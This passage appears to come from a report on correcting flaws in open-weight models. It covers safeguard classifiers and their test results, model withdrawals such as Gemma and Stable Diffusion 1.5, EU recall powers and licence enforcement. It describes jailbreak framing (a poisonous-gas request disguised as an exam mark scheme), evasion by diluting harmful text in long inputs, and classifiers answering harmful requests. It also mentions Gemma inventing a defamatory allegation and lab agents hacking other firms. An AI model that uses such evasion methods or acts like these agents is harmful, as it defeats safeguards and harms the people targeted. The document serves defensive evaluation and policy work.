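IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, released in April 2026, has built-in criteria for harm and jailbreaks and also accepts criteria that the operator writes. It answers yes or no, with or without written reasoning. In IBM's own results, listed on Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1* page, the score for following criteria with several conditions rose from 45.8% in version 3.3 to 84.4%, where guessing would get 50%. General safety detection got slightly worse, so an operator who uses only the built-in criteria may have little reason to upgrade.

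Granite Guardian can also check whether a reply is supported by a source document. That check would suit the flaw in the invented Heron model, which drops the word "not" from summaries of safety notices, but Heron makes this mistake in Portuguese, and IBM has trained and tested Granite Guardian only on English.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of classifiers for Taiwan, tests a strict version, which treats controversial text as unsafe, and a loose version, which treats it as safe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) found in *LongGuard* that, on texts of about 256 words, the strict version caught 88% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 15% of the harmless ones, while the loose version caught 57% and wrongly flagged 4%.

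Google designed ShieldGemma for use with specific policies. Its results can depend heavily on how the operator words the prompt. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested the 2-billion-parameter version with seven prompt formats, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### From a reported jailbreak to an update

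Suppose someone reports that the homework helper will explain how to make a poisonous gas if a pupil asks for the mark scheme of an imaginary chemistry exam. A classifier trained only on this prompt would miss the same request framed as a revision guide, so the first step is to collect variants of the prompt.

*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2025) describes how IBM does this. The team started with a small set of known jailbreaks, extended it with automated attack tools, and tested whether the results worked on Granite and another model. They also had a language model disguise ordinary harmful requests using 24 rewriting strategies, sometimes three at a time. To limit false alarms, they generated harmless requests that look dangerous, such as questions containing a word with both a violent and an innocent meaning. The school's version would need many real chemistry mark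 schemes.

People then label the examples. For the earlier *Granite Guardian* report by Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), three people labelled each one. They agreed least about which prompts were jailbreaks, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.86 for violence, where 1 is perfect agreement. Disagreements like this limit how accurate the finished classifier can be.

The maintainer can now retrain the classifier on a mix of the new examples and old ones. If the classifier takes a written policy as input, the operator can instead add a sentence to the policy forbidding instructions for making a poisonous gas, even when they are written as a mark scheme, a story or a translation.

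Either change needs a test on ordinary requests before release. If the new version flags none of 300 randomly chosen harmless messages, its false-alarm rate is probably below 1%. The old tests should also be rerun, since training a classifier to catch one jailbreak can make it worse at catching another.

Updating a safeguard classifier can be much quicker than correcting the main model. The update can't damage the main model's skill at mathematics or writing, so nobody has to test those again, and an operator can reverse a bad update in minutes. But a classifier with open weights is a downloaded file too, and an operator who misses updates to the main model may also miss updates to the classifier. A new policy for the classifier is easier to distribute because it is only a page or so of text.

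OpenAI gives the clearest documented cases of quick updates. Its internal policy-reading classifier, Safety Reasoner, lets it change the policies on its live services faster than retraining would allow. OpenAI also published policies for gpt-oss-safeguard on six subjects, including dangerous challenges and violent role-play, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). A school already running that classifier could have started testing the policies the same day, without downloading new weights.

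Developers have also used known attacks to retrain classifiers. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* says that Granite Guardian's training data included examples from IBM's attacks on older Granite models. But there seems to be no public case in which an outsider's report can be traced to a dated classifier update. Meta invites reports of vulnerabilities in Llama Guard 4 and says only that it will look into improvements for future versions.

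### What happens in a million requests

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its classifier detects 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It therefore catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests and misses 100. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests, so only about one flag in 12 is correct.

If the service blocks everything flagged, it turns away 9,990 people who did nothing wrong. If it asks staff to review the flags at a minute each, they need about 180 hours. The result changes a lot with the assumptions:

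| Assumptions | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900 of 1,000 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Higher threshold: 70% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 700 of 1,000 | 999 | 41% |
| 1% of requests are harmful | 9,000 of 10,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| A second classifier reviews every flag | 855 of 1,000 | 999 | 46% |

The last row assumes that the second classifier confirms 95% of the correct flags and clears 90% of the false ones. This is the most attractive option for an operator that has the resources for it, because the slow classifier reads only the 10,890 flagged requests instead of all one million. OpenAI does this for subjects such as biology and self-harm, using a small, fast classifier to choose what Safety Reasoner reads. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of the computing power in some of its recent launches.

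Real false-alarm rates can be far higher than 1%. Meta reports that on its own test, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of harmful English replies and wrongly flags 11% of harmless ones, though the test may contain more borderline cases than ordinary traffic does. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests safeguards for AI systems that control robots. Every safeguard made attacks succeed much less often, but one blocked 91% of safe instructions, while with another the robot completed almost as many safe tasks as it did with no safeguard. An operator who looked only at the attack results could easily choose the safeguard that blocks most safe instructions.

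### Unfamiliar attacks

Developers' scores and public benchmarks may overstate how well a classifier handles a newly reported jailbreak, because its training data may include prompts similar to the test prompts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B came third on GuardBench, a collection of 40 datasets from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and IBM says its top four models scored 85% or 86%. The same model scored 55.5% on Young's test, which used different prompts.

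Young tested ten classifiers on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from public collections and 145 new. Most of the new ones disguised a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard 8B had the best overall accuracy, but it scored 91.0% on the public prompts and only 33.8% on the new ones. Young concludes that every model did substantially worse on unfamiliar attacks.

That conclusion is too broad. The public set included 500 harmless conversations, which most of the classifiers easily classified correctly, while 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful. Young's totals show that Qwen3Guard did get much worse at catching harmful prompts, from about 90% of the public ones to about a third of the new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B appeared to drop from 51.1% to 24.8% overall, but it caught only about one in five harmful prompts in each set. It did poorly on jailbreaks in general, for which Meta offers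 a separate classifier, Prompt Guard.

Some of Young's labels are also debatable. In one new prompt labeled harmful, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. A classifier that sees only this message could reasonably let it through. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, which is small compared with Qwen3Guard's drop but large enough to make the ranking of the others uncertain.

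Young also found that Nemotron-Safety-8B, from NVIDIA, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B answered the harmful request instead of judging it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, respectively. To guard against this, the application should never show a classifier's text to users, and should treat anything except a valid verdict as a reason to block or review.

### Other languages

In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers in ten African languages. They started with risky questions written by 155 experts in fields such as health and law. GPT-5 turned each question into a short policy, and other models wrote two conversations, one that followed the policy and one that broke it. The researchers machine-translated everything and removed poor translations. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100), which combine the share of violations caught with the share of flags that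 were correct.

| Classifier | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

The test favours gpt-oss-safeguard, because each conversation breaks a tailored rule that may not match any of Llama Guard's or Qwen3Guard's categories. The drop within each row is therefore more informative than the gap between rows. Someone using gpt-oss-safeguard for Swahili speakers should probably keep the policy in English, especially with the larger version. The ordinary gpt-oss-20b scored 98.5 in English, slightly above the safeguard version, so an operator may not need a dedicated classifier to apply a policy.

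Losses were smaller in other tests. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), changing the language reduced detection by only about one percentage point on average across five small general-purpose models. One of them, Nemotron Nano 9B, lost 5.5 points in the least-resourced languages, so the average is a poor guide to any particular classifier. On a public multilingual benchmark, the strict 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard had F1 scores between 85.7 and 89.8 across the languages listed in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026).

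Llama Guard 4 has a clearer weakness. By Meta's own figures, it catches 69% of harmful replies in English but an average of 43% in seven other languages. *Exstill* (2026), written by the makers of a rival classifier, compared several models on 72,229 items in six languages. Llama Guard 4 scored 13 to 15 F1 points below the makers' own 4-billion-parameter model in English, and further below it in the other languages. Qwen3Guard's 4-billion-parameter version scored highest, a more believable result because it puts a competitor first.

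### Long texts and conversations

Chen and colleagues hid a harmful passage in harmless text from Wikipedia and tested 15 classifier set-ups at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, detection fell by 50 percentage points:

| Classifier | Harmful texts caught at 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 88% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56% | 7% |
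| ShieldGemma 9B | 41% | 0% |

To find out whether length itself was the problem, they also filled long texts with copies of the harmful passage. Detection fell much less, from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. As the harmless text grew, the classifiers gave the harmful passage a smaller share of their attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input.

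Operators can split a long text into pieces and check each one, which improved results without retraining. But each piece adds another chance of a false alarm. If each has an independent 1% chance, a harmless text in 16 pieces has a 15% chance of at least one flag. The operator would need a higher threshold or a second check on anything flagged.

Long conversations are harder to screen because someone can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. Splitting the text could then hide the pattern. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard can read earlier messages, but *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that their developers don't report how quickly these classifiers detect risk building up over a conversation. Young tested only single messages, and Abdullahi and colleagues used conversations of three to five turns, so neither study answers that question.

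### A hospital, a hobbyist and a criminal

A hospital that runs an open model for its staff would probably welcome a classifier, which it could run on its own computers so that patients' details never leave the building. But Llama Guard 4's default categories of unsafe content include specialised medical advice, which the hospital wants from its model. A policy-reading classifier suits the hospital better, because its own clinicians can write the rules. For urgent questions, the hospital should flag doubtful answers but still show them, because blocking a dose calculation could hurt a patient.

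A hobbyist who runs a model on a home computer has less to gain from a safeguard classifier. Llama Guard 4 needs about 24 gigabytes of memory at its published precision, which may be more than the main model uses. Smaller classifiers exist, including a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, but the hobbyist is the only user and may see no point in blocking their own requests. They might still install a check that stops an agent from deleting important files.

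A criminal who wants the model's help with fraud can run it without the classifier, however accurate the classifier is. Leaving the classifier out takes no skill or fine-tuning.

### Hosts that serve many users

Defenders of classifiers can reply that many people, including some criminals, use open models through a hosting company and can't remove a classifier that the company runs. One classifier can cover all of the host's customers at a modest cost. DeepInfra charges $0.18 per million tokens for Llama Guard 4, so checking a million messages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $180.

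A host can also close the account of someone who repeatedly triggers the classifier, which a single check can't do. If the classifier catches 90% of attempts, someone who tries ten unrelated variants has a 65% chance of getting at least one through, but they will usually trigger several flags along the way.

How much classifiers run by hosts achieve depends on how much use goes through hosts, and there seem to be no public figures on how the use of open models splits between hosted and local copies. Download counts can't provide that split because they don't show how many people use each copy. Even if hosts handled a large share of all use, they wouldn't necessarily handle as large a share of the harmful use, since people who want to misuse a model have the most reason to run it themselves or find a host that doesn't filter.

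Hosts may also let their customers decide whether to use a classifier. DeepInfra sells Llama Guard 4 as a separate model, and nothing on its page indicates that it applies the classifier to the other models it hosts. Someone who reports a jailbreak can make a host's decision easier by including a tested classifier policy and a set of harmless prompts that resemble the jailbreak. The host can then measure false alarms on its own traffic before turning the policy on.

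## Withdrawing or recalling a released model

If a flaw is too serious to leave to a classifier, the developer may decide to stop offering the model. People call this "taking the model down", but that can mean any of four actions, most of which don't change copies that have already been downloaded.

### Four kinds of withdrawal

A company can end a hosted service by no longer running the model for other people. Everyone who relied on the service then loses the model at once or gets a different one. According to its *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5* page, DeepInfra replaced an old image generator because few customers used it, and now redirects their requests to another model so their software still works.

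Delisting means removing the weights from a hub. Operators who have saved the files can keep using the model, but programs that download the files whenever they start on a new machine will fail.

A developer can also ask operators to delete their copies. This is the only one of the four acts aimed directly at the people running the model, and it works only if they hear the request and agree to it. Finally, a regulator can order the developer to recall the model.

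| Act | Effect on new users | Effect on downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a hosted service | They lose that service but may find the model elsewhere | None |
| Delisting | They need another source | None, unless the operator's software downloads the files again |
| Asking operators to delete | None | Willing operators delete theirs if they hear of the request |
| Legally ordered recall | The developer stops supplying the model | The developer has to try to get them out of use |

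### Gemma leaves AI Studio

On 30 October 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google's chief executive about Gemma, the company's family of open models. According to Blackburn (2025), when Gemma was asked whether she had been accused of rape, it invented an allegation involving a state trooper, got the year of her election campaign wrong by 11 years and supplied fake links to news articles. She asked Google to explain the failure and to shut the model down until the company could control it.

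Google removed Gemma from AI Studio the next day. VentureBeat's *Developers beware* quotes Google's explanation that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there. Google said it had never meant Gemma for consumers and wanted to prevent "confusion". It did not describe the model as defective. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, found the explanation vague and connected the removal to the senator's letter, which she had published hours earlier.

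Developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface, and those who had downloaded the weights still had them. In a second letter, Blackburn (2025) objected that the removal did nothing about the hundreds of applications already built on those weights. She was right, but shutting the models down completely, as she demanded, would have done nothing about them either.

Her stronger argument was that the harm was avoidable, because Gemini, Google's main hosted model, did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. Google can put filters around Gemini that it can't force on people who run Gemma themselves. But it could have trained Gemma to decline questions like this one and released the corrected version. That would have helped people willing to install it more than the change to AI Studio did.

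The Center for Data Innovation's *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google’s AI* (2025) calls a shutdown an overreaction, because developers use these small models for tasks that require no knowledge of politics, such as answering questions about a product. It also reports that the model gave nearly identical answers about several Democratic senators. This is good evidence against Blackburn's charge of political bias, but it makes the flaw look worse, because a model that invents accusations against politicians of both parties can harm more people.

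Google also faces a lawsuit in Delaware over 22 false statements by its AI tools, brought by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom Blackburn had mentioned at a Senate hearing. Starbuck says Google's legal department had already received two notices about the problem. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Adams reasoned that the responsible staff might have known of the false statements from the notices and did not correct them "even while they could do so". If so, that would help Starbuck prove that Google acted knowingly or recklessly.

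The ruling only allows the case to continue, and nobody has yet tested the facts. If its reasoning survives, developers will have a strong incentive to act on reports about models they host. The reasoning is harder to apply to copies that other people run, because the developer can't correct them, though it can stop supplying new ones.

Gemma was back on AI Studio by 2 April 2026, when Google (2026) added two Gemma 4 models. Soon afterwards, Google emailed users that it would stop hosting Gemma 3, according to a user in the forum thread *Gemma 3 discontinued* whose chat application used Gemma 3 for light work. In another thread, *Gemma 3 API not working*, users describe getting an error message instead of an answer. Neither thread mentions defamation. The response to Blackburn's complaint had not cut these developers off from hosted Gemma 3, but ordinary retirement did, and people with their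 own copies were unaffected both times.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappears and returns

Stable Diffusion 1.5, released by the AI company Runway in 2022, makes images from written descriptions. It belongs to a family of image generators trained on LAION-5B, a huge index of online images and their captions. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to child sexual abuse images. LAION, the non-profit behind the index, withdrew it immediately and published a cleaned version eight months later, with more than 2,000 links removed.

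Cleaning the index did not change the models already trained on it. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, as saying the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images. Stanford had called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

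Runway removed that version from Hugging Face in late August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked the company why the model was still public. The timing suggests that his question had some effect, but Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained".

By 7 September, an account with one listed member had uploaded the model to the same hub again, under the description "Legacy deprecated Stable Diffusion models". Hugging Face has since shown 2.36 million downloads for this copy, and 476,000 for a related model that fills in missing parts of an image. Runway's page had never been the only source. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) names Civitai, a site for sharing image models, as another host.

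Runway could do little to prevent this, because the model's licence gives everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to copy and distribute it. A commenter had quoted those terms in 2022, when Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down as a leak of its intellectual property. Stability AI had donated computing power for training the model. In *🚩 Report : Legal issue(s)*, julien-c posted the request publicly on Hugging Face's behalf and invited Stability AI and Runway to respond. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability AI withdrew its request.

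Runway's removal of its Stable Diffusion v1.5 page was mostly an inconvenience for people who wanted the model. aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, was trying to train a custom version when the page went missing, and another user supplied the address of the new copy. muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, told users of a related model to switch as well. Other people archived the model. ZXC172, in *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive*, cites the removal as background to one re-upload. PromptLayer's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* says another, by Comfy-Org, has the same hash as the original.

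Neither Google nor Runway appears to have asked operators to delete anything. Such a request might have persuaded some people who used Stable Diffusion 1.5 for ordinary pictures and didn't know about the abuse images, but not people who wanted the model for illegal images. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

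### Arguments for and against delisting

Delisting a model makes it harder to get, which can deter people with only a passing interest. Someone following an old tutorial may give up at a missing page, as aki0327 might have done without a reply. The new copy's 2.36 million downloads show that many people or programs found it anyway, but the number who gave up is unknown because there is no matching figure for Runway's page.

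A withdrawal can also warn people that a model is dangerous, but only if the developer says so. Google cited confusion and Runway cited a lack of maintenance, so neither explanation gave operators a reason to stop using their copies. The reason a developer gives may affect the use of existing copies more than the withdrawal itself does.

There is also a moral argument for withdrawal that doesn't depend on how many copies disappear. A company that knows its model readily produces child abuse images should stop supplying it, even if others continue to.

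The drawbacks of withdrawal are easier to overlook. Deleting a model's page usually also deletes the model card and the discussions where users reported faults and shared workarounds. The developer also loses the best place to post a warning or a corrected version. Somebody who re-uploads the weights may copy the old card but is unlikely to keep it up to date.

When a model is withdrawn, researchers also lose a common reference point. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the most advanced. If DeepSeek deleted the weights, researchers checking an earlier finding would have to confirm that they had the same files as the original study.

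Unofficial copies also create a new danger, because whoever controls a popular re-upload can change its files. Adding just a few lines can make a chat template malicious. An archived copy that matches the original hash is safer, but users need to know that hash to check the copy, and the developer has deleted the page where they would most likely look for it.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by removing the weights but keeping the model's page online. The page should give the real reason for the withdrawal, the hashes of the withdrawn files and the name of a replacement, and researchers could apply for access to the old weights. A developer that finds a hidden backdoor should do this immediately. If a model sometimes invents accusations, a prominent warning and a corrected version would probably do more good than withdrawing the model, because most operators use it for tasks unrelated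 to this flaw.

The case for delisting is much stronger when abuse images are involved, and it extends to copies. Runway could have asked Hugging Face to block files with the same hashes, which would have stopped exact re-uploads but not altered ones. Re-uploading is common. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes software that copies models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches.

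Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives people partial access to a model before publishing the weights. If testers find a serious flaw during that period, the developer can still withdraw the model from everyone.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, developers no longer have sole control over whether a model is withdrawn. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may, where "necessary and appropriate", request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request that the provider comply with its ordinary duties under the Act, or reduce a serious systemic risk that an official evaluation has identified.

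The Commission's AI Office can begin with a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This makes a negotiated fix more likely than a recall.

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), they include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The risk of such a fine makes a request under Article 93 harder to refuse.

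There is no public sign that the Commission has used Article 93 to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Euronews reported that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The investigation followed incidents in which the companies' agents had hacked other firms, and lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

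Recalls seem unlikely to become routine. The European Commission says it prefers to start with technical dialogues with providers. Its staff is also small for the job. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report recommending that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### What a recall could mean for weights

The Act defines the recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to have it returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, but it doesn't define the recall of a model. If the Commission applied the same idea to weights, returning them would achieve nothing, since an operator can send back a file and still have a copy. The developer would have to persuade operators to stop using the model or delete it.

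A car maker can recall a faulty car because registration records show who owns it, but an open-weight developer has no comparable list of who has its model. According to The Next Web (2026), people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants by April 2026. Google could send an automated message to the makers of the variants on public hubs, and ask hubs and hosting companies to stop offering the model. However, it could not reach most private operators, or check whether those it reached had deleted the model.

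The word "aims" may therefore matter a good deal, because a developer could comply by making a serious effort even if most copies survived. The Commission would need to define a serious effort. It could reasonably require a public notice with hashes, direct contact with the largest repackagers and hosts, and a replacement model where one exists.

Article 93 is also directed at providers. The Act's definition of making a model available, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, includes free supply, but only "in the course of a commercial activity". Google's release of Gemma would probably qualify. A volunteer's re-upload of a withdrawn model might not, so the Commission could end the official supply but have no clear power under this article over the re-uploaded copy.

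Other rules can apply to some of the people who use a model. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). A company that sells an image service built on Stable Diffusion 1.5 has to take that ban seriously, whatever Runway does. The ban is much harder to enforce against someone who generates images in private.

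### The cost of replacing a model

An operator willing to stop using a recalled model still needs a replacement. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models. Its examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They were worried about the models' origin rather than a particular flaw, but an operator would face the same work after a recall.

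The scale of adoption makes the warning plausible. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025 were based on Chinese models. Replacing a Chinese model could also have meant a worse product at the time. In December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users compare answers. The researchers caution that developers can game such rankings, and a year-old ranking is weak evidence of the choice a company has today.

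How long a switch takes depends on what the company has built. If a feature only sends prompts to a model, engineers may need to adjust the prompts, the chat template and the way the model calls tools, and then test the result. If the company has fine-tuned the model, it has to repeat the fine-tuning on the replacement. It may also need new hardware, or find the replacement too slow, as the developer with the Gemma chat application did.

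Suppose a company has ten features built on Qwen. Seven would take two weeks each to move to another model, and the other three, which use fine-tuned versions, would take ten weeks each. That is 44 weeks of work, or about five months for two engineers. Most companies in this position could switch well within a year.

Removing the models from a whole supply chain would take longer, because each company may have to wait for its supplier. If the company buys software from a supplier whose own supplier uses Qwen, and each of the three takes five months, the total is 15 months. Dealing with models whose origin nobody recorded would add to that. So the chairs' estimate seems too long for a typical company but reasonable for removing Chinese models from all American products. The chairs also had a reason to stress the difficulty, since they wanted companies to stop adopting the models.

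The chairs recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. A contract rule could remove copies already in use because it gives the companies running them a reason to stop. Alibaba would not have to cooperate, or even know which companies were running Qwen. The rule would not apply to companies with neither federal contracts nor sensitive infrastructure, and a contractor that didn't know its model was a Qwen derivative could break it by accident.

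Operators can make a future withdrawal less disruptive by recording which model each product uses and what that model was derived from. They can also keep their own set of test questions and periodically run it on a second model, so they know what they would lose by switching.

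## Licence terms as a means of correction

A developer that withdraws a flawed model can ask operators to delete their copies, but operators can refuse unless the law or the model's licence requires them to comply. A licence sets the terms on which people may use, alter and share a model. In principle, it covers copies that people downloaded long ago, including those whose operators don't want a correction. But developers have rarely tried to enforce licence terms against operators, and American courts might not support them if they did.

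### What a licence can require

Six kinds of licence term could help a developer deal with a flaw. An acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses, such as fraud. A termination clause lets the developer revoke the licence of anyone who breaks its terms, and a deletion clause then requires that person to erase the model. An update clause requires operators to move to the latest version. Some developers also reserve a right to restrict use remotely. A pass-on clause requires anyone who shares the model or a derivative to attach the same terms.

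The table compares Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025); *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), which covers Stable Diffusion 1.5; and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to Gemma models before Gemma 4. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences.

| Term | Llama 4 | CreativeML Open RAIL-M | Gemma before version 4 | Apache 2.0 and MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
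| Termination for misuse | Yes | No explicit clause | Yes | No |
| Deletion after termination | Yes | No | Yes, including derivatives | No |
| Duty to use the latest version | No | Reasonable efforts | Only in the first terms, from February 2024 | No |
| Right to restrict use remotely | No | Yes, if the use breaks the licence | Yes, if Google reasonably believes the use breaks the terms | No |
| What people must pass on | The whole agreement | The licence and its use restrictions | The terms and their use restrictions | The licence text and notices |

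The update clause is the only one of these terms aimed at correcting flaws, and developers have largely abandoned it. *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (August 2022) requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version". Its successor, *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), omitted that duty three months later. Google included a similar duty in its first Gemma terms. Willison (2024) objected that one of the main reasons to run your own model is to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. Google had removed the duty from its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2024) by 1 April, less than six weeks after the launch.

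A lawyer writing for Sonar, which makes tools for checking code, called the update clause "in some ways the most radical" part of these licences. It gives an outside party control over running systems, which many companies would dislike more than a list of forbidden uses. It also leaves unclear what happens when an update is designed to block a feature the operator has added. These are good objections to requiring operators to install every update. A narrower clause could require them to deal with a named, serious flaw by a certain date, using either the new version or a workaround.

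The right to restrict use remotely is useful mainly when the developer, or a company working with it, hosts the model. A file of weights on someone's own computer doesn't contact the developer, so the developer has no way to disable it. The developer could try to build an off switch into a loader, but operators can usually run the same weights with a different loader.

### One flaw under each licence

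Suppose a text model falsely says that a local councillor has a fraud conviction, and its developer releases a corrected version. A local news site keeps the old version in its chatbot because the site's prompts don't work properly with the new one.

The Llama 4 licence doesn't let Meta demand the update, so Meta would have to find a breach. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids generating content that violates other people's rights, which a false accusation of fraud may well do. It also forbids failing to tell end users about an AI system's known dangers, and the site would know about the danger once Meta had written to it. If Meta terminated the licence, the site would have to delete the model. Meta could therefore insist that the site stop the accusations, but the site could do that with a filter and keep the old weights.

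If the model were released under the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence, its developer could ask the site directly to update. The site might answer that it had made reasonable efforts and that the new version didn't work. If it refused, the developer would have few sanctions, because the licence doesn't require deletion and makes the copyright permission irrevocable. The developer could argue that the permission still depends on obeying the conditions, but it would need a court to agree.

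Google could have required anyone bound by the February 2024 Gemma terms to make reasonable efforts to use the updated model. The later terms say only that Google may update Gemma, so the operator need not adopt the update. Under those terms Google, like Meta, would need a breach before it could act against the operator. Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also forbids content that violates an individual's rights. Google reserves the right to change that policy, so it could prohibit using the uncorrected version for questions about real individuals, but a court might not apply the new rule to someone who had accepted the old one.

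Under an Apache or MIT licence, the developer can only ask a site to remove a flawed version of a model. The site may keep that version, alter it and give it to others. This applies to DeepSeek's R1, IBM's Granite 3.3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.

Licence terms are even less useful against a flaw that harms only the operator, such as an agent deleting the wrong files. Accidentally deleting your own files isn't a forbidden use, so only an update clause would apply, and the operator probably wants the correction anyway.

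One rule in the Llama policy does target unwilling operators. It forbids people to intentionally remove safety measures, so anyone who trains the refusals out of Llama 4 appears to break the licence. Meta can demand that they delete the modified model, but it then has to enforce that demand.

### From a breach to a remedy

For a licence to correct an unwilling operator's copy, all of these have to be true:

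1. The developer learns of the breach.
2. It can identify the operator.
3. It has a right that a court will enforce.
4. It can sue in a court with power over the operator.
5. The court can order something that changes what the operator does.

A developer usually learns of a licence breach on private hardware only if the operator publishes the output, sells a product or writes a paper, or if someone reports it. Meta, for instance, has an address for reporting licence violations.

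The developer may know that somebody is breaking its terms without knowing who. Meta distributes Llama through Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Hugging Face and many other companies, so no single list shows who has it. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) argues that cloud companies hide the licences in practice, even though they preserve the legal obligations in theory. A business that rents access to a model through one of these companies may never see the terms it must follow.

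The Llama 4 licence requires all disputes to be heard in the courts of California, and the Gemma terms require them to be heard in Santa Clara County, California. This is convenient for suing an American company, but a foreign operator with no property or business in the United States could ignore the judgment unless a court in its own country enforced it.

Even clearly winning a lawsuit over a licence breach may achieve little. Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, points out that a lawsuit can recover only what the offender has to give, which may be just a promise to stop. A court can order someone to delete a model, but it can't easily check for a copy on a spare hard drive. A company is more likely to obey, because its employees would risk punishment for hiding a copy.

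These difficulties multiply. The chances below are invented, and each assumes that the steps above it have succeeded:

| Step | Large American company | Anonymous fraudster |
|---|---|---|
| Developer learns of the breach | 50% | 5% |
| Developer identifies the operator | 90% | 20% |
| Developer has an enforceable right | 40% | 40% |
| A court has power over the operator | 95% | 50% |
| The remedy ends the forbidden use | 90% | 20% |
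| All five | 15% | 0.04% |

If courts settled the law entirely in developers' favour, the chance of success against the company would rise from 15% to 38%, but against the fraudster it would still be only 0.1%. Clearer law would therefore help mainly against operators whom the developer can already find.

### Whether developers have an enforceable right

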